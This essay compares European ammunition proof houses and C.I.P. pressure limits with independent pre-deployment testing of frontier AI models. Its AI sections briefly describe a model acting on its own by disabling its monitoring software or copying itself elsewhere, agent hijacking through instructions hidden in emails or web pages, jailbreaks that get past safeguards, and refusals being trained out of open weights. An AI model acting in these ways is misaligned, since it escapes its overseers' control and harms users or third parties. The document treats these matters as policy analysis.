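# Ammunition proof houses as a model for compulsory independent testing of AI models before release

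## What proof houses do and why they are compared with AI testing

A proof house is an official or officially authorised body that tests firearms, and approves and inspects ammunition, before either goes on sale. Sixteen countries, most of them in Europe, run proof houses under rules set by the Permanent International Commission for the Proof of Small Arms, known by its French initials, C.I.P. In these countries a company may not sell a rifle to the public until a proof house has fired it, or a new kind of cartridge until a proof house has approved it. Since about 2023, governments, companies and researchers have argued over whether the most capable AI models should have to pass an outside test before release. Ammunition approval is a working example of such a test in another field.

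### Proving guns and approving ammunition

The older of a proof house's two jobs is proof, which means firing an over-powered cartridge in a gun and inspecting the gun before and after. Staff first gauge the chamber, the barrel and the fit of the cartridge against the breech, according to the Birmingham Proof House's *Proof House Services*. They then look the gun over and fire it only if it seems sound. The proof cartridge produces a pressure 25% to 30% above the highest mean pressure listed for ordinary cartridges of that calibre. Under the London and Birmingham Proof Houses' *Rules, Regulations and Scales Applicable to the Proof of Small Arms* (2006), a gun fails if the firing has materially changed it. A gun that passes receives marks on its barrel and action, but it loses its proof if someone later enlarges the bore beyond the tolerance or replaces a highly stressed part.

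Proof houses test-fire every gun, but they can test only a sample of ammunition, because a cartridge can't be sold once it has been fired. If the sample passes, the proof house grants type approval, also called homologation, to that kind of cartridge. Each lot, meaning a batch of one type of cartridge made from the same components on the same loading machine, must then be checked separately. In these tests, the tester fires cartridges with their normal charge and measures whether the pressure stays low enough.

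The two jobs depend on each other. For the 8 × 56 mm Mannlicher-Schönauer, an old hunting cartridge, C.I.P.'s data sheet limits the mean pressure of commercial cartridges to 3,200 bar (Pmax) and sets the proof pressure a quarter higher, at 4,000 bar. Proving rifles would be worth much less without limits on ammunition, since a rifle that had withstood about 4,000 bar in proof could still burst if a careless manufacturer sold a cartridge that developed 5,000. The West German government gave this reasoning in a bill of February 1980, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Waffengesetzes* (1980). Fixed dimensions and pressures for each calibre let gun designers build for a known load and give ammunition makers a limit to stay within. In TIRMAG's *L'effet banana split!* (2023), an article in a French shooting magazine, Marc Pirlot, the director of C.I.P.'s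 permanent bureau, said the mission is to avoid the "banana split" effect, in which a barrel peels open.

### One cartridge from application to sale

When a British manufacturer has a new load in a rifle calibre that C.I.P. already lists, it applies to the proof house, which inspects the factory's gauges and its pressure barrels, the heavy barrels used to measure the pressure a cartridge develops. A company without this equipment can have a recognised body do the testing. The proof house then runs the type test on cartridges from series production, using twice as many as a later lot test would need. It checks markings and dimensions, measures the mean pressure and checks whether the cartridges function safely. A manufacturer that passes receives a certificate naming the company, the ammunition and the inspection mark it may use, while one that fails may apply again with new batches.

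From then on, every lot needs its own test, which the maker usually carries out under the proof house's supervision. According to C.I.P.'s *Ammunitions*, each box must carry the proof house's mark. British rules also require the maker's name, the lot number and the quantity. That one mark allows shops in all the member states to sell the box. The proof house returns at least once every three years to check the equipment and the maker's test records and to watch one lot being retested.

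A new calibre has no entry in C.I.P.'s tables, so there is no agreed limit to test it against. The proof house may instead use the maker's own specifications, which it verifies and sends to C.I.P.'s bureau in Brussels. Testers in other member states may rely on these specifications until a plenary session of C.I.P. adopts final figures.

### How ammunition control joined gun proof

Rulers made proof compulsory long before anyone could measure the pressure inside a barrel. Maximilian I of Habsburg ordered it in Styria, now divided between Austria and Slovenia, by a decree of 12 September 1501. London followed in 1589. In Liège, Maximilian Henry of Bavaria imposed it on 10 May 1672 and created the proof house there. In Birmingham, the gun trade asked for a proof house and paid for it, and Parliament established it by an Act of 1813, to which the Birmingham Proof House traces its statutory testing.

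The principal British statute is still the *Gun Barrel Proof Act 1868*, which replaced an Act of 1855. According to the Birmingham Proof House's *Legislation*, nobody may sell, exchange, export or pawn a small arm that lacks valid proof, and the maximum fine is £5,000 for each offence. An unwitting buyer commits no offence.

International recognition of proof marks dates from 15 July 1914, when Belgium, France, Germany and Italy signed a convention in Brussels on the initiative of Joseph Fraikin, the director of the Liège proof house. Because the treaty itself contained the technical specifications, every government had to ratify every change. The Belgian government admitted in the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention pour la reconnaissance réciproque* (1970) that amendments could not keep up with the technology.

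That bill asked parliament to approve a replacement, the Convention of 1 July 1969, made in the name of the governments of Austria, Belgium, Chile, Czechoslovakia, France, Italy, Spain and West Germany. The new treaty contains the lasting promises, chiefly that each state will recognise the others' marks, and leaves technical matters to C.I.P. decisions. It came into force on 3 July 1971, according to UK Parliament's *Convention for the Reciprocal Recognition of Proof Marks of Small Arms*. Anyone drafting a compulsory test for AI models, which change much faster than cartridges, would face the same choice between writing the limits into the law and leaving them to a technical body.

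The 1969 Convention also gave C.I.P. the task of seeking common methods for checking ammunition. Decision XV-7 later obliged member states to require type approval, lot tests and periodic official inspection. It covered cartridges already on the market as well as new ones.

The sources differ slightly on when compulsory ammunition approval began, but they place it in the first half of the 1980s, more than 480 years after the decree in Styria. Britain passed the *Gun Barrel Proof Act 1978* (UK Parliament, 1978) to join the Convention, and joined in March 1980. A minister then told the House of Commons that the ammunition decision would become obligatory in 1985 (Hansard, 1981). Since the decision gave all members five years to comply, it must have entered into force in about 1980. Under the German bill, type approval was to start on 1 January 1981, with three years' grace for types already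 in production and five for stock already in the trade. TIRMAG gives 1984 as the year from which every cartridge on sale needed approval.

C.I.P.'s *Organisational Diagram* lists sixteen current members: Austria, Belgium, Chile, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Portugal, Russia, Serbia, Slovakia, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some older C.I.P. pages list fourteen because Portugal and Serbia joined in 2025. Each member must have at least one proof house, and TIRMAG counted 25 in the fourteen countries that were members in 2023.

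National delegations, which include industry representatives and proof-house staff, normally meet in plenary session every two years. They vote by majority, but any state can veto a decision within six months of formal notice. The organisation is small given the influence of its decisions. Pirlot put each country's contribution at €10,000 a year.

The United States is outside this system. SAAMI, an association of about fifty manufacturers, sets standards there instead, but they have no legal force. According to TIRMAG, selling guns or ammunition in the country without SAAMI's validation is still risky because it could lead to lawsuits.

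### Testing AI models before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini "everything machines" in its essay *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). Other companies build such models into many kinds of products, which inherit some of the models' abilities and weaknesses. A regulator responsible for one sector or use sees only some of these products.

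An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model the steps of a cyberattack and count how many it completes, or examine whether it could help someone make a biological weapon faster. The result depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing power and training that testers use to bring out the model's abilities. A model that fails a task when given one plain prompt may succeed when it can run programs and try fifty times, so a low score can result from poor elicitation as well as from a lack of ability.

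Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its release to customers or the public. A third-party tester is neither the developer nor the developer's customer, and may be a company, a university or a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Developers already test their own models, but Anthropic argued that self-testing leaves the decision to a single private company, whereas the public needs tests that it can trust and that apply to every frontier developer. Companies also cannot get some of the necessary knowledge, since questions about weapons can involve classified information. Longpre (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that these systems have so many possible flaws, and so many users around the world, that internal teams need independent experts to find what they miss. Anthropic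 has a commercial stake in any testing rule, but it argued for one that would be inconvenient for itself, and it expected outside testing to become a legal condition of wide deployment. It also conceded that nobody yet knew which standards a model should have to meet, so AI testers are often in the same position as a proof house testing a new calibre.

The objections are mostly about cost and competition. *Proof of claims and trustworthiness*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, judged it impractical to require certification of all AI systems. It found that some commentators strongly supported licensing high-risk general models before deployment, or at least reviewing them deeply. It also reported a worry that licensing would favour established companies. Anthropic shared that worry, arguing that an accurate test helps companies with money if it is hard to administer. It added that an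 easy test is no use to anyone if it measures the wrong thing. In the spring of 2026 the White House was considering federal vetting of new models, according to press reports discussed in Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026).

### The precedents people use

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, found in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that people who want stricter AI regulation refer most often to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before a company can market it. In the examples it collected, Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms", and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability. Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested a government licence for deploying frontier models widely, and pointed to air travel, power generation and banking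 as well as drugs. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied that such licensing would lead to technological stagnation.

AI Now took no position on whether to create a new agency. Its main finding, which limits the analogy, was that drug-style approval suits particular applications of AI much better than the general models underneath them. A tester can say what an application is for and check whether it works safely, but nobody can list all the possible harms of a general model in advance.

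Writers also compare AI testing with aviation. Breaking Defense's *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023) presented a Space Force major's lessons from flight testing, and Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* included civil aviation among its eight case studies.

Steam boilers are the closest precedent to ammunition because they burst when the pressure inside exceeds their strength. In 1838 the US Congress ordered steamboat inspections but left each inspector to decide what counted as safe, and boilers kept exploding. An Act of 1852 listed permitted boiler materials and required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure. Scattered local officials enforced the rules until Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

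Nobody seems to have argued in print from proof houses to AI, so the comparison has to start from the rules of proof. Those rules have some advantages over the medicines model. Ammunition approval measures a narrow hazard, and the tester need not decide whether the cartridge is useful to its buyer. Anthropic hoped that AI testing would let countries experiment with recognising each other's results, which C.I.P. members have done with proof results for decades. But the narrow scope is also a weakness, because approval protects the shooter from a bursting gun and does not protect people in the line of fire, while much of the concern about frontier models is about harm to people other than the user.

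In both type approval of ammunition and pre-deployment testing of AI models, a tester examines a sample, such as cartridges from a lot or answers from a model, and on that evidence approves a far larger number that nobody will examine. How much further the resemblance goes depends on the details of the ammunition regime: the danger it covers, the numerical limit, the instrument used to measure against that limit, the sample size, the unit that receives approval, the choice of tester, and the legal force of the mark.

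## Which dangers the approval covers

### What can go wrong when a cartridge fires

When the firing pin hits the primer, a small explosive cap in the base of the cartridge, the powder burns within a few thousandths of a second and the gas drives the bullet up the barrel. It also presses the thin wall of the cartridge case against the chamber, sealing the rear of the gun. The shooter's face is often only a few centimetres behind that seal.

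Excess pressure, the best-known failure, can come from too much powder, the wrong powder, or a bullet that sits so far forward that it jams against the rifling. The barrel or the locking parts may break. A cartridge can also hurt the shooter at normal pressure. If the base of the case splits, hot gas and bits of brass blow back through the action. If the case tears in two, the front half may stay in the chamber and obstruct the next round. Too little powder is also dangerous, because the bullet may stop halfway up the barrel. The next shot then runs into it and can burst a sound gun even with an ordinary charge.

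A pressure limit alone would miss several of these failures, so the rules add a functional safety test, in which the tester fires sample cartridges and watches what happens to the case, the gas and the projectile. The London and Birmingham Proof Houses treat these defects as critical:

- gas escaping to the rear, beyond the breech
- the projectile, or part of it, seizing in the barrel
- the case tearing, with all or part of it staying in the barrel
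- the case separating completely
- the base of the case splitting
- in blank cartridges for alarm guns, any fragment or particle that pierces a sheet of paper 1.5 metres from the muzzle

If the tester finds one of these defects, the lot goes back to the maker. The test gun for shotgun cartridges must have the largest chamber and headspace that C.I.P. permits (headspace is the room the closed breech leaves for the cartridge), because a weak case is most likely to fail when it has the most room to stretch.

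The tester also inspects cartridges before firing, and the rules tolerate some faults but not others. Depending on the size of the lot, a sample may contain at most two to eight cases with a crack of up to 3 mm at the mouth. No cartridge may have a longer crack, a ruptured base or the wrong calibre. The primer must not stick out from the base, because a closing breech could strike it.

The paper test for blanks is the only item on the critical list that concerns what leaves the muzzle. A blank should make a noise and throw nothing dangerous forward, so a fragment that pierces paper is a defect. A hunting cartridge is meant to send a projectile out of the muzzle at high speed, so the same event is not a defect there. The rules can make this distinction because each product has an agreed use, which a general-purpose AI model lacks.

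### Whom the approval protects

Spain's proof regulation, the *Reglamento de pruebas de armas de fuego portátiles y sus municiones* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1979), gives proof houses the task of guaranteeing the shooter's personal safety. It excludes accuracy, range and muzzle velocity from the compulsory tests on the ground that they affect only the makers' interest in their brands.

C.I.P. has a similar view of its work. Its quality manual, which Spain published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio para el reconocimiento recíproco de Punzones de Prueba de Armas* (2025), names civilian users of guns and cartridges as the beneficiaries, whose safety every process serves. The manual's other interested parties are manufacturers, the European Union, SAAMI, equipment suppliers and countries that want to join, but not people whom a user might shoot.

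Bystanders get some protection, since a bursting gun can injure people standing next to the shooter. Under the British rules, a member state may urgently withdraw a batch of ammunition that endangers "the user or third parties". That power deals with faulty ammunition, so a proof house would have no reason to act if cartridges used in a murder had worked properly. Criminal law and licensing cover deliberate shootings. In Britain, the Firearms Act 1968 requires a police certificate for a rifle and its ammunition, and Germany has had separate statutes for proof and weapons licensing since 2003.

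C.I.P. does try to prevent loading mistakes. A 20-gauge shotgun cartridge is thin enough to slide into a 12-gauge barrel and lodge there. A shooter who then sees an empty chamber may load a 12-gauge cartridge behind it. C.I.P. at first asked national delegations to recommend yellow cases for 20-gauge cartridges. A decision of November 2021, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio para el reconocimiento recíproco de Punzones de Prueba de Armas* (2023), makes yellow compulsory for that gauge and forbids it for all other shotgun cartridges. The same set of decisions bars a new cartridge if it would fit and fire in a gun built for a similar cartridge with a lower pressure limit, with an exception for high-performance ammunition. These rules can keep a careless shooter from loading the wrong cartridge, but they don't prevent deliberate killing with correctly loaded ammunition.

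### Steel shot, a hazard the pressure limit missed

Lead shot poisons waterfowl, and governments have been restricting it. In December 2015, the European Commission asked its chemicals agency to prepare a case for restricting lead gunshot in wetlands, according to a later regulation on EUR-Lex. Defra's *UK REACH restriction for lead in ammunition* (2025) records that Britain decided on 27 June 2025 to restrict lead shot and bullets for live quarry and target shooting, with exemptions.

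Many hunters who give up lead switch to steel, which is much harder. Lead pellets deform as they pass through the choke, the narrowing at the muzzle of many shotguns, but steel pellets barely do, so they can scratch or bulge the barrel even when the pressure is legal. Legal pressure also doesn't stop them from bouncing off rock and other hard surfaces.

In response, C.I.P. began to adopt a separate set of limits in the early 1990s. In the British text of 2006, the pellets' Vickers hardness, measured by pressing a diamond point into the metal, must be below 110 at the surface and below 100 at the core. A protective layer must keep the shot from scraping the barrel at any temperature from −20 °C to +50 °C. The tester measures the shot's velocity 2.5 metres from the muzzle, and also its momentum (mass times velocity). Each box must carry the warning "Beware of ricochets, avoid firing at rigid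 and hard surfaces".

The 2006 rules allowed a standard 12-gauge steel cartridge 400 metres per second. By February 2017 the limit was 425, according to the Munich proof house's information sheet, Beschussamt München's *Verwendung von Stahlschrotmunition in geeigneten Waffen*. The limits on momentum and pellet size had not moved. A cap of 12 newton-seconds allows about 30 grams of shot at 400 metres per second but only about 28 grams at 425, so a maker who uses the extra speed has to load less steel. The Munich sheet lists these limits, with the second number in each name giving the cartridge length in millimetres:

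| Steel-shot cartridge | Largest pellet for any choke (mm) | Highest velocity (m/s) | Highest momentum (Ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/70 standard | 3.25 | 425 | 12.0 |
| 12/70 high performance | 4.00 | 430 | 13.5 |
| 12/76 high performance | 4.00 | 430 | 15.0 |
| 16 standard | 3.00 | 390 | 9.5 |
| 20/70 standard | 2.60 | 390 | 9.3 |
| 20/70 high performance | 3.25 | 410 | 11.0 |
| 20/76 high performance | 3.25 | 430 | 12.0 |

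High-performance cartridges may be fired only in guns that have passed a special steel-shot proof. Their pellets may be larger than those in the table if the gun's choke narrows the barrel by no more than half a millimetre.

The limits on speed, momentum and pellet size protect the gun and therefore the shooter. Ricochets also threaten other people, and C.I.P. relies largely on the printed warning to prevent those injuries. The Munich proof house tells shooters to heed the warning because pellets within the hardness limit are still hard enough to rebound.

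Testing for new hazards also requires new equipment. The *Convenio para el reconocimiento recíproco de Punzones de Prueba de Armas* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2022) includes an April 2021 decision that a proof house in a country joining C.I.P. must have access to hardness and deformation tests for lead-free shotgun cartridges, either in-house or through a contractor.

### Malfunction, misuse and harmful action by an AI model

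AI dangers fall roughly into three classes. The first is malfunction, where the model fails at what its user reasonably wants, for instance by giving a wrong drug dose or deleting files the user meant to keep. The second is misuse, where the model harms other people by doing what its user asks, such as writing a program to break into a hospital's computers. The third is harmful action by the model itself, where it does something neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as disabling the software that monitors it or copying itself to another machine.

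People classify these dangers differently. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, listed loss of control as a malfunction, along with unreliability and bias. That makes sense in one respect, since nobody wants a model to escape control or a cartridge case to split. But a capable model acting against instructions could harm people who have never used it, whereas a split case injures people within a few metres.

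Official testers have focused mostly on misuse. When the US Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it directed the centre towards demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. UK AISI also tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, but it pays more attention than CAISI to what models might do on their own. In 2025, for example, it published tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet.

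The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves the testing mainly to developers. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks from their most advanced models:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the model

The weapons and cyberattack risks come mostly from people misusing the model, while loss of control comes from the model's own actions. Manipulation can come from either, depending on whether a person instructed the model to do it.

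None of these programmes focuses on everyday errors, although they are the nearest thing in AI to what a proof house looks for. A model could routinely invent court cases for lawyers and still do well on tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

### When the ability is also the product

A model that can find a flaw in a company's server software can help the company repair it or help a thief break in. Knowledge of how viruses spread can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. A regulator who capped these abilities would also take them away from defenders and vaccine designers.

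Shooters often want more pressure, because it usually makes the bullet faster, and that's why high-performance cartridges exist. But no shooter wants more pressure than the gun can bear. C.I.P. can therefore set the limit according to the gun, and a shotgun cartridge that develops up to 1,050 bar is legal for guns that have passed a stronger proof. AI developers try something similar when they give vetted security researchers a less restricted model. Their task is harder because they have to predict what a person will do, whereas a proof mark shows that a barrel has already withstood a known load.

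A dangerous AI ability is more like the lethality of a bullet. A cartridge that can kill a deer can also kill a person, and a proof house doesn't reject it for that reason. Tests of whether an AI model can help with weapons or cyberattacks therefore examine the kind of danger that ammunition approval leaves to other laws.

### Tests of malfunction and of safeguards

A defender of the comparison can reply that some official AI tests do look for defects. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which included tests of agent hijacking. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and a model working for somebody else reads and follows them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on the American models. Hijacking resembles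 a cartridge failure because the user has done nothing wrong and may be harmed, and no honest buyer wants a model that strangers can take over.

CAISI also tested safeguards with a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI had tested the safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases.

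A safeguard test works rather like the paper test for blanks. The developer has promised that the model will refuse certain requests, so the tester can count an answer to one of them as a defect without deciding whether knowledge of chemistry is good or bad. A proof-house approach can therefore cover a good deal of misuse.

Testing a model's refusals works only while the developer controls access to the model. If anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, users can train the refusals away, and the tester must again assess what the model is able to do. People also keep inventing new ways around safeguards, whereas the physics acting on a gun barrel doesn't change. And someone must decide which requests a model should refuse, which means judging what people are likely to do with the answers, a judgement a proof house never has to make about a shooter.

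Given this reply, the comparison holds for hijacking, everyday errors and, where the developer keeps control of the model, safeguards. A test that strictly followed the proof-house pattern would still leave out dangerous abilities themselves, which are the main reason governments began testing frontier models.

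## How a danger is turned into a numerical limit

### Three pressures for one rifle cartridge

Paul Mauser designed the 7.65 × 53 mm Argentine cartridge for a military rifle of 1889, and European factories still load it for hunters. C.I.P.'s data sheet *7,65 x 53 Arg* (1984) sets Pmax, the highest mean pressure allowed for commercial cartridges, at 3,900 bar, which is nearly 4,000 times atmospheric pressure.

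C.I.P. limits the mean pressure because cartridges vary slightly, for example in the amount of powder or the thickness of the brass. But a lot with an acceptable mean can still contain dangerous cartridges. If half of a lot developed 3,000 bar and the other half 4,800, the mean would be 3,900, exactly the Argentine's Pmax. C.I.P. therefore also sets a limit for individual cartridges, PK, at 1.15 times Pmax, or 4,485 bar for the Argentine. C.I.P.'s *Decision XXXIII*, which defines the symbols, calls PK the "maximum statistical individual pressure". The tester uses the mean and spread of the sample to estimate how high the pressure of single cartridges in the lot may go, so an erratic lot can fail even if every cartridge fired stayed below 4,485 bar.

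The gun has a separate limit, PE, which is the lowest mean pressure that proof cartridges may develop. For the Argentine it is 4,875 bar, or 1.25 times Pmax. A rifle that passes has withstood 975 bar more than the mean limit for its ordinary ammunition, and 390 bar more than the ceiling for a single cartridge.

The proof multiple depends on the class of arm, but it is 1.30 for pistols and revolvers, for shotguns, and for rimfire cartridges, which carry the priming compound in the rim of the case. The pistol and revolver figure comes from the Austrian Standards Institute's *Pistolen- und Revolverpatronen* (2013), which reprints C.I.P.'s data for use in Austrian law. The shotgun figure comes from C.I.P.'s *Calibres of smoothbore centre fire shotguns* (1984), and the rimfire figure comes from data sheets that the Czech standards gazette printed in February 2025 (Úřad pro technickou normalizaci,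 metrologii a státní zkušebnictví's *Věstník Úřadu pro technickou normalizaci, metrologii a státní zkušebnictví* (2025)).

| Cartridge | Class | Pmax (bar) | PK (bar) | PE (bar) | PE ÷ Pmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.65 × 53 Argentine | rifle | 3,900 | 4,485 | 4,875 | 1.25 |
| 35 Whelen | rifle | 4,000 | 4,600 | 5,000 | 1.25 |
| 9 mm Luger | pistol | 2,350 | 2,703 | 3,055 | 1.30 |
| 6.35 Browning | pistol | 1,200 | 1,380 | 1,560 | 1.30 |
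| 22 Long Rifle | rimfire | 1,700 | 1,955 | 2,210 | 1.30 |

Although the percentage is smaller for rifles, the margin in bar is larger because their pressures are much higher. Fixed multiples also make mistakes easy to catch. The Austrian summary table gives the 357 Magnum revolver cartridge a mean limit of 3,000 bar and an individual ceiling of 2,450, but the ceiling can't be lower than the mean limit. Multiplying 3,000 by 1.15 shows that the ceiling should be 3,450.

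High-performance shotgun cartridges have a limit of 1,050 bar. Multiplying that by 1.3 gives 1,365 bar, and the London and Birmingham Proof Houses require 1,370 bar for proof. The same proof pressure reads as 1,200 bar on the older crusher gauge, in which the gas squashes a small metal cylinder, so any limit in bar has to be stated with the type of gauge used.

### What the overload shows

The British rules make the proof shot harder on the gun than the pressure alone would. Staff lightly oil metal cartridge cases before firing them. An oiled case grips the chamber wall less, so more of the force reaches the breech.

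Under C.I.P.'s *Individual Proof of Weapons* (2014), the proof house must reject a gun after firing if the barrel has widened anywhere, an essential part has cracked, the primer has been pierced or the gap at the breech has grown beyond the permitted maximum. If the result leaves any doubt about the gun's strength, staff fire more proof cartridges. A used gun with corrosion must go through triple proof.

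C.I.P. recognises that a barrel's steel and wall thickness are major safety factors, but it leaves both to the gunmaker and tests the finished gun. A rifle that survives 4,875 bar might burst at 5,500 or at 9,000. The proof house learns only that the margin is at least 25%, which is all the ammunition maker needs to know.

### The largest cartridge in the smallest chamber

The same cartridge develops more pressure in a tight chamber than in a roomy one, so a limit of 3,900 bar would mean little without a standard chamber. The data sheet for the Argentine has one column for the largest permitted cartridge and another for the smallest permitted chamber:

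| Dimension (mm) | Largest cartridge | Smallest chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the case | 53.60 | 53.70 |
| Diameter near the base | 12.01 | 12.05 |
| Diameter at the mouth of the case | 8.78 | 8.80 |
| Diameter of the bullet, and of the bore where the rifling begins | 7.94 | 8.00 |
| Distance from the base to the shoulder | 44.60 | 44.50 |

Cartridge makers may go below the figures in their column, and gunmakers may go above those in theirs, within tolerances. This lets a factory in Serbia and a gunsmith in Spain make compatible products without speaking to each other.

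Differences of a tenth of a millimetre matter here. If the case is too long, its mouth runs into the narrowing at the end of the chamber, which pinches the brass around the bullet and raises the pressure. The shoulder, where the case narrows towards the bullet, is the only place in the table where the largest cartridge is bigger than the smallest chamber. This type of case rests on its shoulder, so in the tightest permitted combination the bolt has to squeeze the brass slightly as it closes. Too much room there would be worse, because the case would stretch on firing and might tear.

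In type testing, every cartridge in the sample must slide easily into a gauge modelled on the minimum chamber. Pressure testing also uses a barrel of minimum dimensions, and for rifle cartridges the main diameters may exceed the minimum by only two or three hundredths of a millimetre. A customer's rifle will usually be roomier than the test barrel and produce less pressure. For type approval, the tester must also choose a lot from the ammunition that develops the highest pressure. The tester therefore fires the strongest version of the cartridge in nearly the tightest legal chamber, and the pressure must still stay below a level that every legal rifle has already withstood.

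Whether a pressure is dangerous depends on the gun, so the limit depends on the gun as much as on the cartridge. An ordinary Argentine rifle round at 3,900 bar is harmless to its rifle, but that pressure is 28% above the level at which proof houses test 9 mm Luger pistols.

### Keeping a strong cartridge out of a weak gun

This arrangement fails if a new, stronger cartridge fits an existing chamber. Suppose a company loaded the Argentine case to a mean of 4,400 bar and sold it under a new name. The mean would be below the 4,875 bar at which the old rifles passed proof. But the ceiling for an individual cartridge, at 1.15 times the mean limit, would be 5,060 bar, so some legal cartridges could overload the old rifles. C.I.P. prevents this with a rule against approving a new round that fits a weaker gun, so the company would have to change the case until it no longer fit the old chamber.

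Revolver makers had found that solution long before C.I.P. wrote the rule. The 357 Magnum was developed from the 38 Special but has a longer case, so that it normally won't fit in a 38 Special cylinder. Its pressure limit is 3,000 bar, while revolvers for the 38 Special pass proof at 1,950 bar.

Under the same rule, C.I.P. also refuses approval to a new cartridge that is weaker than the old one, although it would be safe in every gun already built for that case. If a company brought out a mild cartridge in the Argentine case, with a limit of 3,000 bar, gunmakers could build light rifles for it and prove them at 3,750 bar. An ordinary Argentine round fired in one of these rifles would exceed the proof pressure.

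Giving similar cartridges the same pressure limit avoids the problem. The 21 Sharp, a new American rimfire cartridge, has almost the same case dimensions as the 22 Long Rifle, and C.I.P. gave it the same Pmax of 1,700 bar.

High-performance shotgun cartridges are exempt, and C.I.P. relies on warnings on the box and marks on the gun to keep them out of weaker barrels. It allows no high-performance category for rifles. A declaration in the British text says that cartridges for rifled weapons must not exceed the mean pressure in the tables.

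### Who chooses the numbers

C.I.P.'s member states adopt the limits by majority. The Czech gazette records one set of decisions, which the delegates took on 14 May 2024. Belgium notified the other governments on 4 June, and the decisions came into force on 4 December, after a six-month period in which any state could object. They added three calibres to the tables and revised four existing entries. One revision changed the Pmax of the 6 mm ARC, an American rifle cartridge that had entered the tables in November 2020, to 3,800 bar.

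C.I.P. also limits energy instead of pressure where pressure is unsuitable, for example where the combustion chamber is so small that a gauge would disturb the pressure, or where the primer alone drives the projectile. One of the new calibres, the Slovenian 5.56 MT-X, has a maximum energy of 8.5 joules instead of a Pmax. The multiples used for proof change too, and the MT-X's proof energy is 9.4 joules, only about 11% above the limit.

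A company with a new calibre does not have to wait for a vote, because the proof house may test it provisionally against the company's own specifications. With two years between plenary sessions and six months for objections, those specifications could remain in use for two and a half years.

Guns have a matching rule. If a gun's dimensions are not yet in the tables, a German proof house may test it using data from the applicant and must then issue a certificate, under the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Allgemeine Verordnung zum Beschussgesetz* (2006). In Britain the proof house fires at least five of the intended cartridges, takes their mean pressure and adds 30%. The margin for rifles in C.I.P.'s tables is 25%, so a British rifle without an agreed limit faces a somewhat harder test.

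The proof house also adds a margin when a new calibre comes from outside C.I.P. and its maker measured pressure by a different method. It multiplies the mean pressure by 1.07, so a mean of 3,700 bar counts as 3,959 bar, and a cartridge with a 3,900 bar limit would fail. This margin allows for uncertainty in the measurement, unlike the proof multiple, which allows for uncertainty about the gun.

A company can choose its own limit, but it has little to gain from a false number. If the limit is too high, the company's guns must survive a proof pressure that is higher still, and if it is too low, its own cartridges fail. The company also cannot choose a high limit for a cartridge that fits somebody else's weaker gun.

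### The thresholds AI companies write

AI developers also set most of their own limits, usually in words. These capability thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards or holds back a release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model crosses it if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021.

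OpenAI describes the harm it wants to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no numerical limit on how much a model may help someone cause that harm. An internal group reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Opus 4 that used a threshold closer to a pressure limit. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which graders scored. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had the model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic had judged that scores five times as high would bring significant extra risk, and that scores up to 2.8 times as high would bring little. The participants with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without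 it.

On a strict reading, the model had passed. Anthropic still released it under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the dangerous level. A cartridge that measures nine-tenths of Pmax passes, since nobody doubts what that measurement means. Anthropic did not trust its number enough to rely on it alone, which was probably wise because the trial was small and the score was for written plans.

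### Acceptance criteria in the EU code

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to write acceptance criteria for each serious risk they identify. The criteria normally use risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. The company then judges whether the risk is acceptable and should go ahead with development and release only if it is.

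The code also calls for a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, improvements made after the test, and safeguards that users get around. But it doesn't specify how large the margin should be or where any tier should begin. The company chooses both and has to justify them to the European Commission's AI Office.

California has taken a similar course. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes how the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The law relies on companies because they hold much of the technical expertise. The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in a bad policy if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait.

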